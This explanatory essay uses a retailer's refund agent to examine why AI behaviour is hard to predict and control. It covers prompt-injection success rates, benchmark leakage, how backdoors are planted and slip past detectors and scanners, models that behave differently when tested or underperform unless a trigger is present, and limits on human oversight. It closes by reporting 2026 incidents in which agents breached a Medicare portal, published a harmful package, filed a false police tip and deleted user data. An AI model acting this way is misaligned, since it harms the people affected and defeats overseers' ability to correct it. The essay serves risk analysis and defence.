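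Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data. If a customer types a database command into the address field, a properly written program stores it as an address. A language model has no such boundary, because it receives everything as "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining prompt injection*). Developers can label the company's instructions and train the model to give them priority. But the labels are tokens too, and the priority is a learned tendency that can fail, not a rule the software enforces. It can also fail by accident, for example if a customer pastes in an old email in which an employee wrote "refund in full" about a different order, and the agent acts on it.

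Anthropic has published detailed success rates for such attacks in its system cards, the reports it releases with new models. In the table, the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, the browser figures for Opus 4.8 from a later VentureBeat article, and the rest from The Decoder. Safeguards are separate filters that check what the agent reads and what it is about to do.

| Model and date of card (2026) | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
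|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Coding, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, May | Browser, per attempt, no safeguards | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8, May | Browser, per attempt, with safeguards | 0.5% |
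| Opus 4.8, May | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, July | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Opus 5, July | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The security firm Gray Swan's benchmark covers irreversible harms such as leaked data and unwanted payments. In September, Anthropic called Fable 5.1 its most robust model on that test. OpenAI has published less. Its April card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. The company acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

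Success rates for attacks on Anthropic's models have fallen quickly, but a single figure doesn't reliably predict how often attacks on the refund agent will succeed. The same Opus 4.6 model resisted every attack in one setting and was easy to hijack in another. Repeated attempts also raise the risk, though by less than they would if each attempt were independent. With an independent 17.8% chance per attempt, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The actual figure was 78.6%, which suggests that attacks always failed in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. Even zero successes in 129 independent trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. At that rate, a retailer that receives 100 hostile messages a month could make about two payments to attackers each month.

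Measured success rates also depend on the attacker's goal. Many tests use an injected goal that has nothing to do with the user's task, such as sending files to a stranger. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) also tested goals close to the task, which for the refund agent might mean refunding the customer the wrong amount. With these goals, the first-attempt success rate on one benchmark rose from 0.7% to 3.4% for Claude Opus 5 and from 0.8% to 13.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within three attempts, it reached 7.5% for Opus 5 and 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff would also find a slightly wrong refund harder to spot than a stolen file.

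Independent testers have also found wide differences between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition in which some scenarios also required the attacker to hide the injection from the user. Contestants got Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to carry out the harmful action about 16% of the time, compared with 1% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. All three models are now old, but a retailer's exposure could still rise or fall severalfold if its supplier switches models.

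### Test questions the model has already seen

The manager's forecast also fails if the agent has already seen her test cases. Suppose the supplier fine-tuned the agent on last year's refund files, including 600 of the 1,000 she drew for her test. If the agent recalls the right decision in all 600 and gets 90% of unfamiliar cases right, it scores 600 + 360 = 960, or 96%. She would then expect four mistakes in every hundred new cases, when the actual rate is ten. On the same assumption about recall, if the agent has seen a share c of the test cases and its success rate on new cases is a, its score is c + (1 − c) × a.

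Questions from public tests can easily end up in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways this can happen. Web crawlers may collect the test files themselves, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Fine-tuning data may contain similar questions, or a developer may deliberately include test questions to raise a score. Only the last is an attack, but all four can inflate the result.

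*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models that have had only pretraining) on 20 public tests. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, in the original order. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 9% for DeepSeek's model. It also copied a typing error from one of the problems.

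The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The lower figure isn't an exact measure of ERNIE's ability either, because the model might have solved some of the leaked questions unaided and the check may have missed other leaks. Two models with similar scores can therefore deserve quite different degrees of trust, as *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also found.

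Leaked tests can affect what an agent does as well as how it scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit of the model Kimi K3.1 on a test whose grading rules are hidden from the agent. In 23% of its attempts, the model stated such rules as if they were part of its instructions, which its predecessor never did. When the auditors edited a task to contradict one of the rules, the model kept following the original rule. A refund agent with the same fault might keep refusing returns made after thirty days even though the retailer had extended the limit to sixty.

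Errors in the test itself can make the score too low, as with the faulty airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues left out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes both problems in a widely used test of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models had often failed and found that 59.4% had serious flaws, such as checks that rejected correct code. That is about 82 of the 500 tasks, so even an excellent programmer would struggle to score much above 84%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%.

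OpenAI tested three models for leaks, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could also reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions given. In one of them, the model's written reasoning used release notes for a later version of the software, which named a feature that the hidden checks required but the task never mentioned. Faulty checks lower a score and leaked answers raise it, so a forecaster who sees only the total can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

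## How the three factors combine

When only one of the three factors is present, the manager still has another way to predict what the refund agent will do. She can test an opaque agent if it responds gradually, analyse a sensitive one if she can read it, and trust a random sample if the data are clean. If all three factors affect the same behaviour, she may have no way to predict it. This argument combines results from testing, cryptography and machine learning. No single study makes all of it, and some parts have much better support than others.

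### Two factors at a time

Suppose the agent is opaque and so sensitive that a comma can change its decision, but the data are sound. The manager can't predict what it will do with the next message, but she can estimate its failure rate from a random sample. An insurer can similarly forecast the number of house fires in a city without knowing which houses will burn.

An agent might instead be opaque and trained on bad data but respond gradually, like the model that learned one clerk's mistake about furniture returns. Nobody can read the false rule in the weights, and if the test files contain the same clerk's decisions, the agent passes. But because the agent responds gradually, it makes the same error on sofas, tables and chairs, so an employee who checks any furniture refund against the policy will find it.

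People can manage sensitivity and tampering together if they can read the system. A dishonest programmer could add a line to the older refund program to pay any claim containing the words "blue heron". Customers rarely write those words, so random tests would miss the line, and tests of similar messages would show nothing odd. A colleague who read the program would see the line, although she might not reach it in a program of a million lines.

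If a neural network learns the same rule from poisoned examples, there is no line of code to inspect. Testing the network on similar messages doesn't reveal the rule, and a random sample of messages almost never contains the phrase that triggers it.

### How many tests are enough

Random testing is the manager's last resort, so its limits matter. If the agent's true failure rate is p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, she needs that probability to be at most 0.05:

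(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which for small p means n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

She therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to support the claim that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 cases. If one test fails, she needs about 47,000 in total. If the agent handled all 1,000 of her old files correctly, that would support only the claim that its failure rate is below 0.3%. To rule out the $50,000 error that happens once in 250,000 cases, she would need 750,000 tests without a failure, which is more than six years of refund requests.

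The rule works for any system, however opaque or sensitive, but the tests must be independent and come from the same mix of messages that the system will later receive. Attackers break these conditions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that detects fraudulent emails. An attacker whose first 100 emails fail learns from them when writing the next one. An analyst who treats the attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed will underestimate the chance that one eventually gets through.

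### The backdoor as the joint case

Suppose a trigger phrase appears in one in a billion messages of the kind the manager tests. The probability that a million tests all miss it is (1 − 10⁻⁹)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99.9%. She would need three billion tests for a 95% chance of including it, which is 25,000 years of messages at 10,000 a month.

The million clean tests show that the agent fails on fewer than about three in a million ordinary messages. But the attacker can put the phrase in every message, and then the agent fails nearly every time.

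Altered data put the rule into the network, and experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that a few hundred documents can be enough. A sharp switch confines the rule to messages with the phrase, and opacity hides it in the weights. Removing any one of these factors gives the manager a chance to keep the rule out or detect it. If the data is verified, the rule never gets in. If the switch is gradual, similar phrases also set off the rule, so testers are more likely to trigger it. If the weights are readable, a reviewer can find it.

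*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The model passes the bank's accuracy test on data the bank has held back. The firm then sells a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells applicants how to change a few digits of their application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model always approves it.

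### The undetectability theorem

Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether the bank could ever find such a backdoor. In their definition, an honest training algorithm produces a classifier h that answers 1 or −1. The attacker's algorithm produces a different classifier, h̃, and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a nearby input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. It follows that h̃ must be about as accurate as h on ordinary data, so triggered inputs must be vanishingly rare there. They proved that such backdoors exist in two settings:

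| | Inspector can only query the model | Inspector sees the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Certain lattice or statistical problems are hard |
| What the attacker changes | Adds a hidden signature check | Only the random numbers used in training |
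| Can an observer copy the trigger? | No | Yes, after seeing one input before and after the change |

The version for any classifier uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a possible signature of the rest and takes over the output if the signature is valid. An engineer who finds this component can't produce an input that triggers it, but the bank could reject the model because the component is there.

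In the version of the backdoor that stays hidden under full inspection, the attacker draws the first layer's weights from a distribution that looks like random noise but has a pattern along a secret direction, which serves as the key. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every value the layer computes, which reverses the answer. The attacker needs to tamper only with the random number generator and can otherwise run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. For one of the two kinds of network, telling these weights from untampered ones would mean solving lattice problems of the kind that underlie modern encryption.

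The theorem has limited bearing on the refund agent. Goldwasser and colleagues call the full-inspection version a proof of concept. It covers networks far simpler than a language model, and it is an open question whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that real networks receive. They also say that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not meet this strict definition of undetectable. But the theorem extends the third factor beyond altered data, because the attacker can corrupt anything that goes into training, including its random numbers.

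Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on attackers who work only through the labels of poisoned examples. A training procedure that installs a trigger rule from, say, 500 labelled examples has learned the rule from them, so a defender with 500 such examples can run the same procedure and get a working copy. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't install it. In experiments on four language models, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

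The proof assumes that the defender has the weights and as many labelled trigger examples as the attacker used. It is about working out the rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The manager has no such examples before an attack, so the result would help her mainly afterwards, once investigators had collected enough fraudulent messages.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to protect against a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces this idea with a program that adds numbers modulo n (the remainder after division by n) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The u cancels out, and the program never receives x and y together.

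Each round uses the program three times, so it fails about 39% of the time (1 − 0.85³). That is worse than asking directly, but the user can repeat the round with new random numbers and take the most common answer. After 101 rounds, the majority answer is wrong about 1% of the time. This works whether the errors are accidental or caused by a backdoor, as long as they are scattered in this way.

The method depends on the correct answers having a structure that lets the user disguise a question through addition and undo the disguise afterwards. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved similar results for answers that are close to linear or polynomial functions, and for a class that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for refund decisions, so the manager can't add a random message to a customer's complaint and subtract it from the reply.

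A simpler defence averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. It blocks triggers that change the input less than these alterations do. An attacker who knows the method can corrupt the model's answers for a range of similar inputs, which makes the average wrong too.

### Detecting backdoors in practice

Backdoors that researchers plant in language models are easier to find than those in the theorem, because the poisoned examples leave traces. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, under 510 different settings. The model often writes out memorised training text, including poisoned examples. The scanner collects strings that recur and tries them in front of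 ordinary questions. It ranks a string higher if attention from the question to the string is weak, and if the replies become less varied and differ from the usual ones. It then checks whether any of the top ten strings markedly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that wrote a fixed hostile sentence when triggered, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. Even a low false-alarm rate matters when backdoors are rare. If 100 of 100,000 models in a public library had backdoors, a scanner that caught 88% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean models would flag 88 bad models and 999 good ones.

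The models had at most 14 billion weights. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model. The scanner also relies on memorisation, but in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorised examples in a model they had backdoored.

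Another method trains a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts don't contain the trigger, the copy learns the ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. On new prompts, the two models' activations differ most where the suspect model does something the copy never learned. For a backdoor triggered by obsessive love of Harry Potter, the mismatch was 204 standard deviations above the level for harmless prompts on triggers, and 3.7 above it on near misses. The method produces a ranking for a person to read rather than a verdict, so it has no simple error rate.

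Both methods benefit because triggers are less sharp than the theory assumes. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often worked, and in the smallest model a single token from it set off the behaviour about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that backdoored models could respond to alternative trigger words and to triggers placed elsewhere in the prompt. This fits the argument about combined factors, since testers have more chances to find a backdoor when inexact triggers also work. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model further to ignore inexact triggers.

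Detection can also happen while the agent is working. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that separated triggered from untriggered prompts with a discrimination score above 99% in models built for the purpose. Whether the manager can use such a monitor depends on how often it raises false alarms. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested a detector for models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. On clean models, the detector flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of harmless prompts, close to its designers' target of 5%. At 10,000 harmless customer messages a month, those rates would send 520 to 760 messages to staff.

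Tests on artificial models may also overstate how well detectors work. Yan, Mo and colleagues note in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that existing methods are highly accurate on standard benchmarks, but they found that success depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues got lower detection rates from two rival methods than the original papers had reported. Some tests are also very small. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used 40 responses from one model, 20 of them triggered. Even if a detector caught all 20, the result would be consistent with a true miss rate of 14%.

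*Pick your Poison* (2023) found that, in image models, more poisoned data makes a backdoor more robust but also easier to detect. An attacker who wants to stay hidden may therefore have to settle for a backdoor that a defender can remove with a little clean data.

### When a model recognises a test

A model can behave differently in testing than in use even if nobody has attacked it. Suppose the supplier trained the refund agent on both simulated and live orders, scoring it for accuracy on the simulated ones and for speed on the live ones. If all the simulated orders had round prices, the agent could learn to check receipts carefully when prices are round and to skip the check otherwise. It would then pass the manager's tests if those also used round prices, but pay out on forged receipts once it was in use.

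The same three factors apply, although nobody intended harm. The test cases aren't a fair sample of real use, though the manager thinks they are. The agent's behaviour depends on a small cue, and she can't tell from the weights whether it uses that cue.

The effect on the score is the same as when test questions leak. If the agent recognises 99% of the tests and makes no mistakes on them, but fails in 1% of all other cases, the tests show one failure in 10,000, while customers experience one in 100. The 3/p rule is valid for real use only if the tests don't differ from real messages in any way that affects the agent's behaviour.

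Haselhorst and colleagues treat backdoors, deliberate underperformance on tests and good behaviour that appears only during training as one detection problem, because in each case the model acts differently under narrow conditions. One model they tested, a version of Google's Gemma 2 from earlier research, answered multiple-choice questions almost at random unless its prompt contained a trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes models that other researchers trained to behave helpfully until a cue such as the current year appeared in their instructions. If the cue is the new year, tests run in December can all miss it, even though it can appear in every message from January.

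Researchers built these models on purpose, so the models show that a network can learn to behave differently during testing, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model. Different behaviour in testing and in use also doesn't prove that a model is hiding anything, since the prompts may differ.

### Do the factors multiply or add?

If the manager counts every wrong payment, the effects of the three factors mostly add up, because many ordinary failures need only one of them. An outdated returns policy would cause errors even in a fully readable program. A sharp thirty-day limit can cause trouble by itself when it is day thirty for the customer but already day thirty-one at the warehouse. A supplier's undisclosed rule against refunding gift cards will surprise the manager even if the agent applies it consistently and all the data are correct. Such failures probably cause most of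 the losses, but nobody seems to have counted them.

Harm that no check could have predicted, by contrast, requires every check to miss. Disaster research has a similar idea. In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) divide risk into a hazard, the people or property exposed to it, and their vulnerability. They note that there is no risk if any of these is absent, which suggests multiplying the factors.

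Multiplying the miss rates of separate checks can badly underestimate the share of faults that escape them all. Suppose reading the model, testing similar cases and random sampling each miss 10% of faults. If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of faults escape all three. But if 5% of faults are backdoors that every check misses, and each check independently misses 5.3% of the rest, each check still misses about 10% overall, while about 5% of faults escape all three, roughly fifty times as many.

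Some experiments have measured how two of the factors interact. In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019) let an attacker alter both the input and the model, and found that each change made the other much more effective. A small experiment in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) came closer to separating the factors. With ordinary training, poisoning the data raised the backdoor's success rate from 0% to 100%. With adversarial training, which makes a classifier less sensitive, the rate stayed between 0% and 5%. If the effects were additive, poisoning would have raised the success rate by about the same amount in both cases.

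The result is less surprising than it looks, because a backdoor by definition needs both poisoned data and a strong response to the trigger. It also measures the success of an attack, not how well anyone could have predicted it. The argument needs one correction too, because the response doesn't have to be non-linear. Manoj and Blum prove that even a linear classifier can have a backdoor if the trigger uses a feature that ordinary data never contain. For example, a refund score could be a plain sum of word weights with an enormous weight on "heron". High sensitivity to a rare feature is enough to isolate such a backdoor.

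Nobody appears to have varied all three factors in one experiment. Researchers could build eight versions of the same system, one for each combination of factors present or absent, and compare how well forecasters predict each version's failures. Opacity and non-linearity would be hard to separate, though, because without the non-linear function between its layers, a network would collapse into a single table of weights, which is much easier to read. The claim that the three factors together are far worse than the sum of their separate effects is well supported for backdoors, where the mathematics is clear, but remains a conjecture for AI failures in general.

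### Risk models that represent dependence

Touzet and colleagues argue that analysts can't assess a complex system by adding up the failure probabilities of its parts, because accidents often come from interactions between the parts, the users and the surroundings. They compare several methods from other industries, which differ in how they represent dependence:

| Method | How it represents dependence | Difficulty for the refund agent |
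|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Traces a harm back to combinations of causes joined by AND or OR | Simple calculations treat the causes as independent |
| Event tree | Follows one event forward through the success or failure of each safeguard | Covers only the branches the analyst thinks of |
| System-Theoretic Process Analysis | Looks for harmful commands and missing feedback, even where no part has failed | Gives no probabilities |
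| Bayesian network | Gives each event a probability that depends on its causes | The assumed causes are hard to verify |
| Copula | Joins separate probability distributions into a joint one | Choosing the right form is difficult |
| Markov chain | Makes each step depend on the one before | Can miss the effect of earlier steps |

A fault tree shows the difference between adding and multiplying. Its minimal cut sets are the smallest combinations of causes that produce the harm. For a wrong payment, loading an outdated policy is a cut set on its own. Another combines poisoned training data, a review that misses the backdoor and an attacker who sends the trigger phrase.

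To calculate the probability of that combination, the analyst has to use conditional probabilities:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the data are poisoned (A), a 90% chance that the review misses the backdoor if they are (B), and a 50% chance that the attacker then uses it (C). Multiplying these gives a 0.45% chance that all three happen. An analyst who replaced the 90% with the review's 10% miss rate for faults in general would get 0.05%, which is nine times too low. A formula from Wisakanto and colleagues, which Touzet and colleagues describe, has the same conditional form. It multiplies the probabilities that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do.

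These methods need numbers that the manager may not have. In *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) argue that for some AI systems nobody can meaningfully assign probabilities to the possible harms, partly because the systems are opaque and have many uses. They leave interactions between risks to future work. A fault tree can still help without probabilities, because it shows which safeguards block several combinations. If software outside the network blocks any payment above $100, neither a backdoor nor an outdated policy can cause a $50,000 loss in a single payment.

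## From unpredictable behaviour to loss of control

A $100 cap limits what the refund agent can lose in a single payment, but it would still let through a thousand wrong payments of $90. Somebody has to notice the first few and step in to prevent the rest. If nobody can do that in time, the agent is out of control as well as unpredictable.

### Control as a loop

According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, many writers warn about losing control of AI without first explaining what control is. The paper defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. People also don't have to direct every part of a process to control it. A delivery company doesn't steer its trucks and a shepherd doesn't guide each sheep, but both can control the result.

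People lose control when they lose either of those abilities, even if the AI system doesn't gain control of anything. The loss can be partial. For example, the manager could lose control of voucher refunds for a week while the retailer stayed in control of its budget.

To achieve a goal in changing conditions, people need to repeat four steps: goal-setting, sensing, decision-making and intervention. A wrong forecast can break any of them.

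| Step | What the manager does | How a wrong forecast breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Set limits | Caps each payment at $100, because she expects large mistakes | The agent makes many small mistakes |
| Observe | Logs every payment | The costliest mistakes are refusals, which aren't in the log |
| Judge | Investigates any day with more than ten complaints | Customers who receive too much money don't complain |
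| Intervene | Plans to switch off the agent and give its cases to two employees | Mistakes peak after Christmas, when two employees can't handle the load |

The plan for Christmas fails because it lacks what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A controller needs enough different responses, and enough capacity, to counter whatever disturbs the system. A heater with only enough power for mild weather can't keep a room warm in a blizzard.

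People's judgement can also get worse with experience. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that users rely on a system more with each satisfactory result, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct this reliance. They also warn that a company can keep a human reviewer who lacks the time, evidence or authority to object.

### When the agent is faster than the reviewer

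The loop prevents a harm only if it finishes first:

time to observe + time to judge + time to intervene < time until the harm is done

Suppose the refund agent spends 20 seconds on each case, writing 1,500 words of reasoning and records before it pays. An employee who reads 250 words a minute needs six minutes to check one case. By the time she finishes, the money has gone and the agent has completed another 18 cases.

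The manager could hold every payment until someone has read the record. That would solve the timing problem, but reading 10,000 cases a month would take 1,000 hours, or about six full-time employees. She could hold only the risky payments, but then she would need to predict which ones are risky.

The time available to intervene can be short. In a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be a simulation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a real public repository. The package stayed online for about an hour, during which 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A reviewer who read the logs once a day would probably have been too late to prevent any of this. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk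 evaluations as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### Whether control needs prediction

A thermostat controls the temperature of a room without a weather forecast. It responds to the temperature itself, whether the room cools because of snow or an open window. A worker who presses the emergency stop on a conveyor belt likewise needs to see that something is wrong, but doesn't need to have foreseen it.

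Even a thermostat depends on one prediction, that turning on the heater will warm the room. If an electrician wires it backwards, it heats a room that is already too hot. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that a good regulator needs a model of what it regulates. A thermostat's model can be very simple. Feedback can therefore replace a forecast of what will go wrong, but people still have to know what their intervention will do.

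Feedback also works only if someone can detect the harm early and reverse it. Suppose an office should stay between 18°C and 22°C, and cools by 1°C every ten minutes with the heating off. If the room starts at 20°C, the thermostat has 20 minutes to respond, so a reading every five minutes is enough but one a day is not. If the room gets too cold, the heater can warm it again.

Stopping an agent doesn't undo many of its actions. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records reports from several developers that the model had deleted important data without permission. Stopping the model would have protected the remaining files but not restored the lost ones. Removing the harmful package from the repository likewise prevented new downloads but didn't undo what had happened on the 15 systems. Stopping an agent can even cause damage if it is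 halfway through moving money between two accounts.

A backup makes a deletion reversible, and a delay before payment gives staff time to detect a mistake. Both reduce how much the manager has to predict. Kasneci and Kasneci propose a similar standard, that errors should stay visible, contestable, containable and recoverable. Their perspective paper contains no new measurements, but it identifies the conditions that feedback depends on. When those conditions aren't met, the manager has to rely on a forecast.

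### The proof that nobody can predict a smarter system

People may be unable to predict in detail what a system more intelligent than any of them will do. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict every decision a superintelligence makes. That person could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no such person can exist.

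The proof applies only to someone who predicts every one of a system's decisions correctly. A person could predict 99% of them and still be less intelligent than the system. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance.

A beginner can also predict a deterministic chess engine's next move perfectly by running a second copy on the same position with the same settings. Someone could reply that the beginner and the copy together are as strong as the engine. That keeps the proof valid but makes it much less relevant in practice, since engineers can use computers to make forecasts too. The harder problem is that an agent's next input often depends on people and websites that the engineers can't copy.

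Without such a copy, a weaker player can't foresee all of a chess engine's moves, because a player who could would be able to play equally well. But the weaker player can foresee who will win. Under the Elo system, which rates chess players by their results, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. An advantage of 400 points gives 0.91, 800 gives 0.99 and 1,200 gives 0.999. As the engine gets stronger, its moves become harder to predict and its victory becomes easier to predict. Yampolskiy makes the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its developers didn't know which moves it would make, only that it would try to win.

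In chess, predicting the outcome is enough because the goal is known and every legal way to reach it is harmless. Outside games, harm often comes from how a system reaches its goal. A manager who orders a highly capable agent to reduce refund fraud can be confident that fraud will fall, but the agent might achieve this by refusing every claim. Yampolskiy argues that a desirable result can be reached in infinitely many ways, most of them unsafe. The proof explains why knowing a system's goal isn't enough to ensure safety, though it doesn't establish that a capable system will choose an unsafe way to reach it.

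The weaker player can also predict that the engine won't move a rook diagonally, because the software that runs the game rejects illegal moves. This is weak predictability, and it holds however much more intelligent the engine is, as long as the engine can't change the rules.

### What computability theory rules out

A second argument for pessimism comes from computer science and doesn't depend on how intelligent the system is. Rice's theorem (1953) applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no general method can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

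Suppose an engineer had a checker that could determine, for every possible program, whether it would ever pay out more than $100. She could take any program T that makes no payments and write a new program that runs T and then pays $101. The new program pays only if T finishes, so the checker would reveal whether T ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

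*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) concludes that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input will harm people. A perfect containment system, which would run every harmless program and block every harmful one, is therefore impossible.

These results are about all possible programs, which leaves several things people can still do with a particular one:

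- They can use a checker that sometimes gives no answer. If it approves only programs that it can prove harmless, it will never approve a harmful one, although it will reject some harmless ones.
- They can limit how long a program runs. A language model computes each token in a fixed number of operations, and the retailer can limit the agent to 50 actions per case. An engineer can then settle what the agent does in one fully specified case by running it to the limit.
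- They can block an action without predicting it, as the $100 cap does if the agent has no other way to pay.

A time limit doesn't make it practical to check every case. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 tokens. Because that number is finite, checking them all is possible in principle under computability theory, but no computer could do it in practice. For the refund agent, the main obstacles are the amount of computation required and the lack of a theory of large networks. Rice's theorem matters less, since it also applies to ordinary software, some of which engineers can still verify.

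Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, deliberately focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and concludes that nobody can make such a system completely safe. But he accepts that engineers can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code and control it fully. Although the refund agent is far more complex, its task has limits and it doesn't rewrite itself, so his worst-case impossibility result doesn't settle what the manager can achieve.

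### What went wrong in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their models had taken unauthorised actions outside the companies' own systems. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents of misbehaviour by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In several cases, the task was harmless but the model carried it out in an unexpected way.

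The best documented case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models broke into a Medicare statistics portal while researching medical spending, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs, but waited until 10 September to email a public address for security tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

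Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, falsely indicating that it might have information about a case. The police learned of this from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that they then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Nobody could have predicted which site would be affected, but anyone who lets a model act on random pages can expect it to encounter forms that it shouldn't submit.

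| Incident | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | Up to 54 days until OpenAI recorded it, 84 until Services Australia noticed the email |
| Unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet (OpenAI) | 26 June | 67 to 96 days until OpenAI discovered it |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 81 days until the police learned of it |
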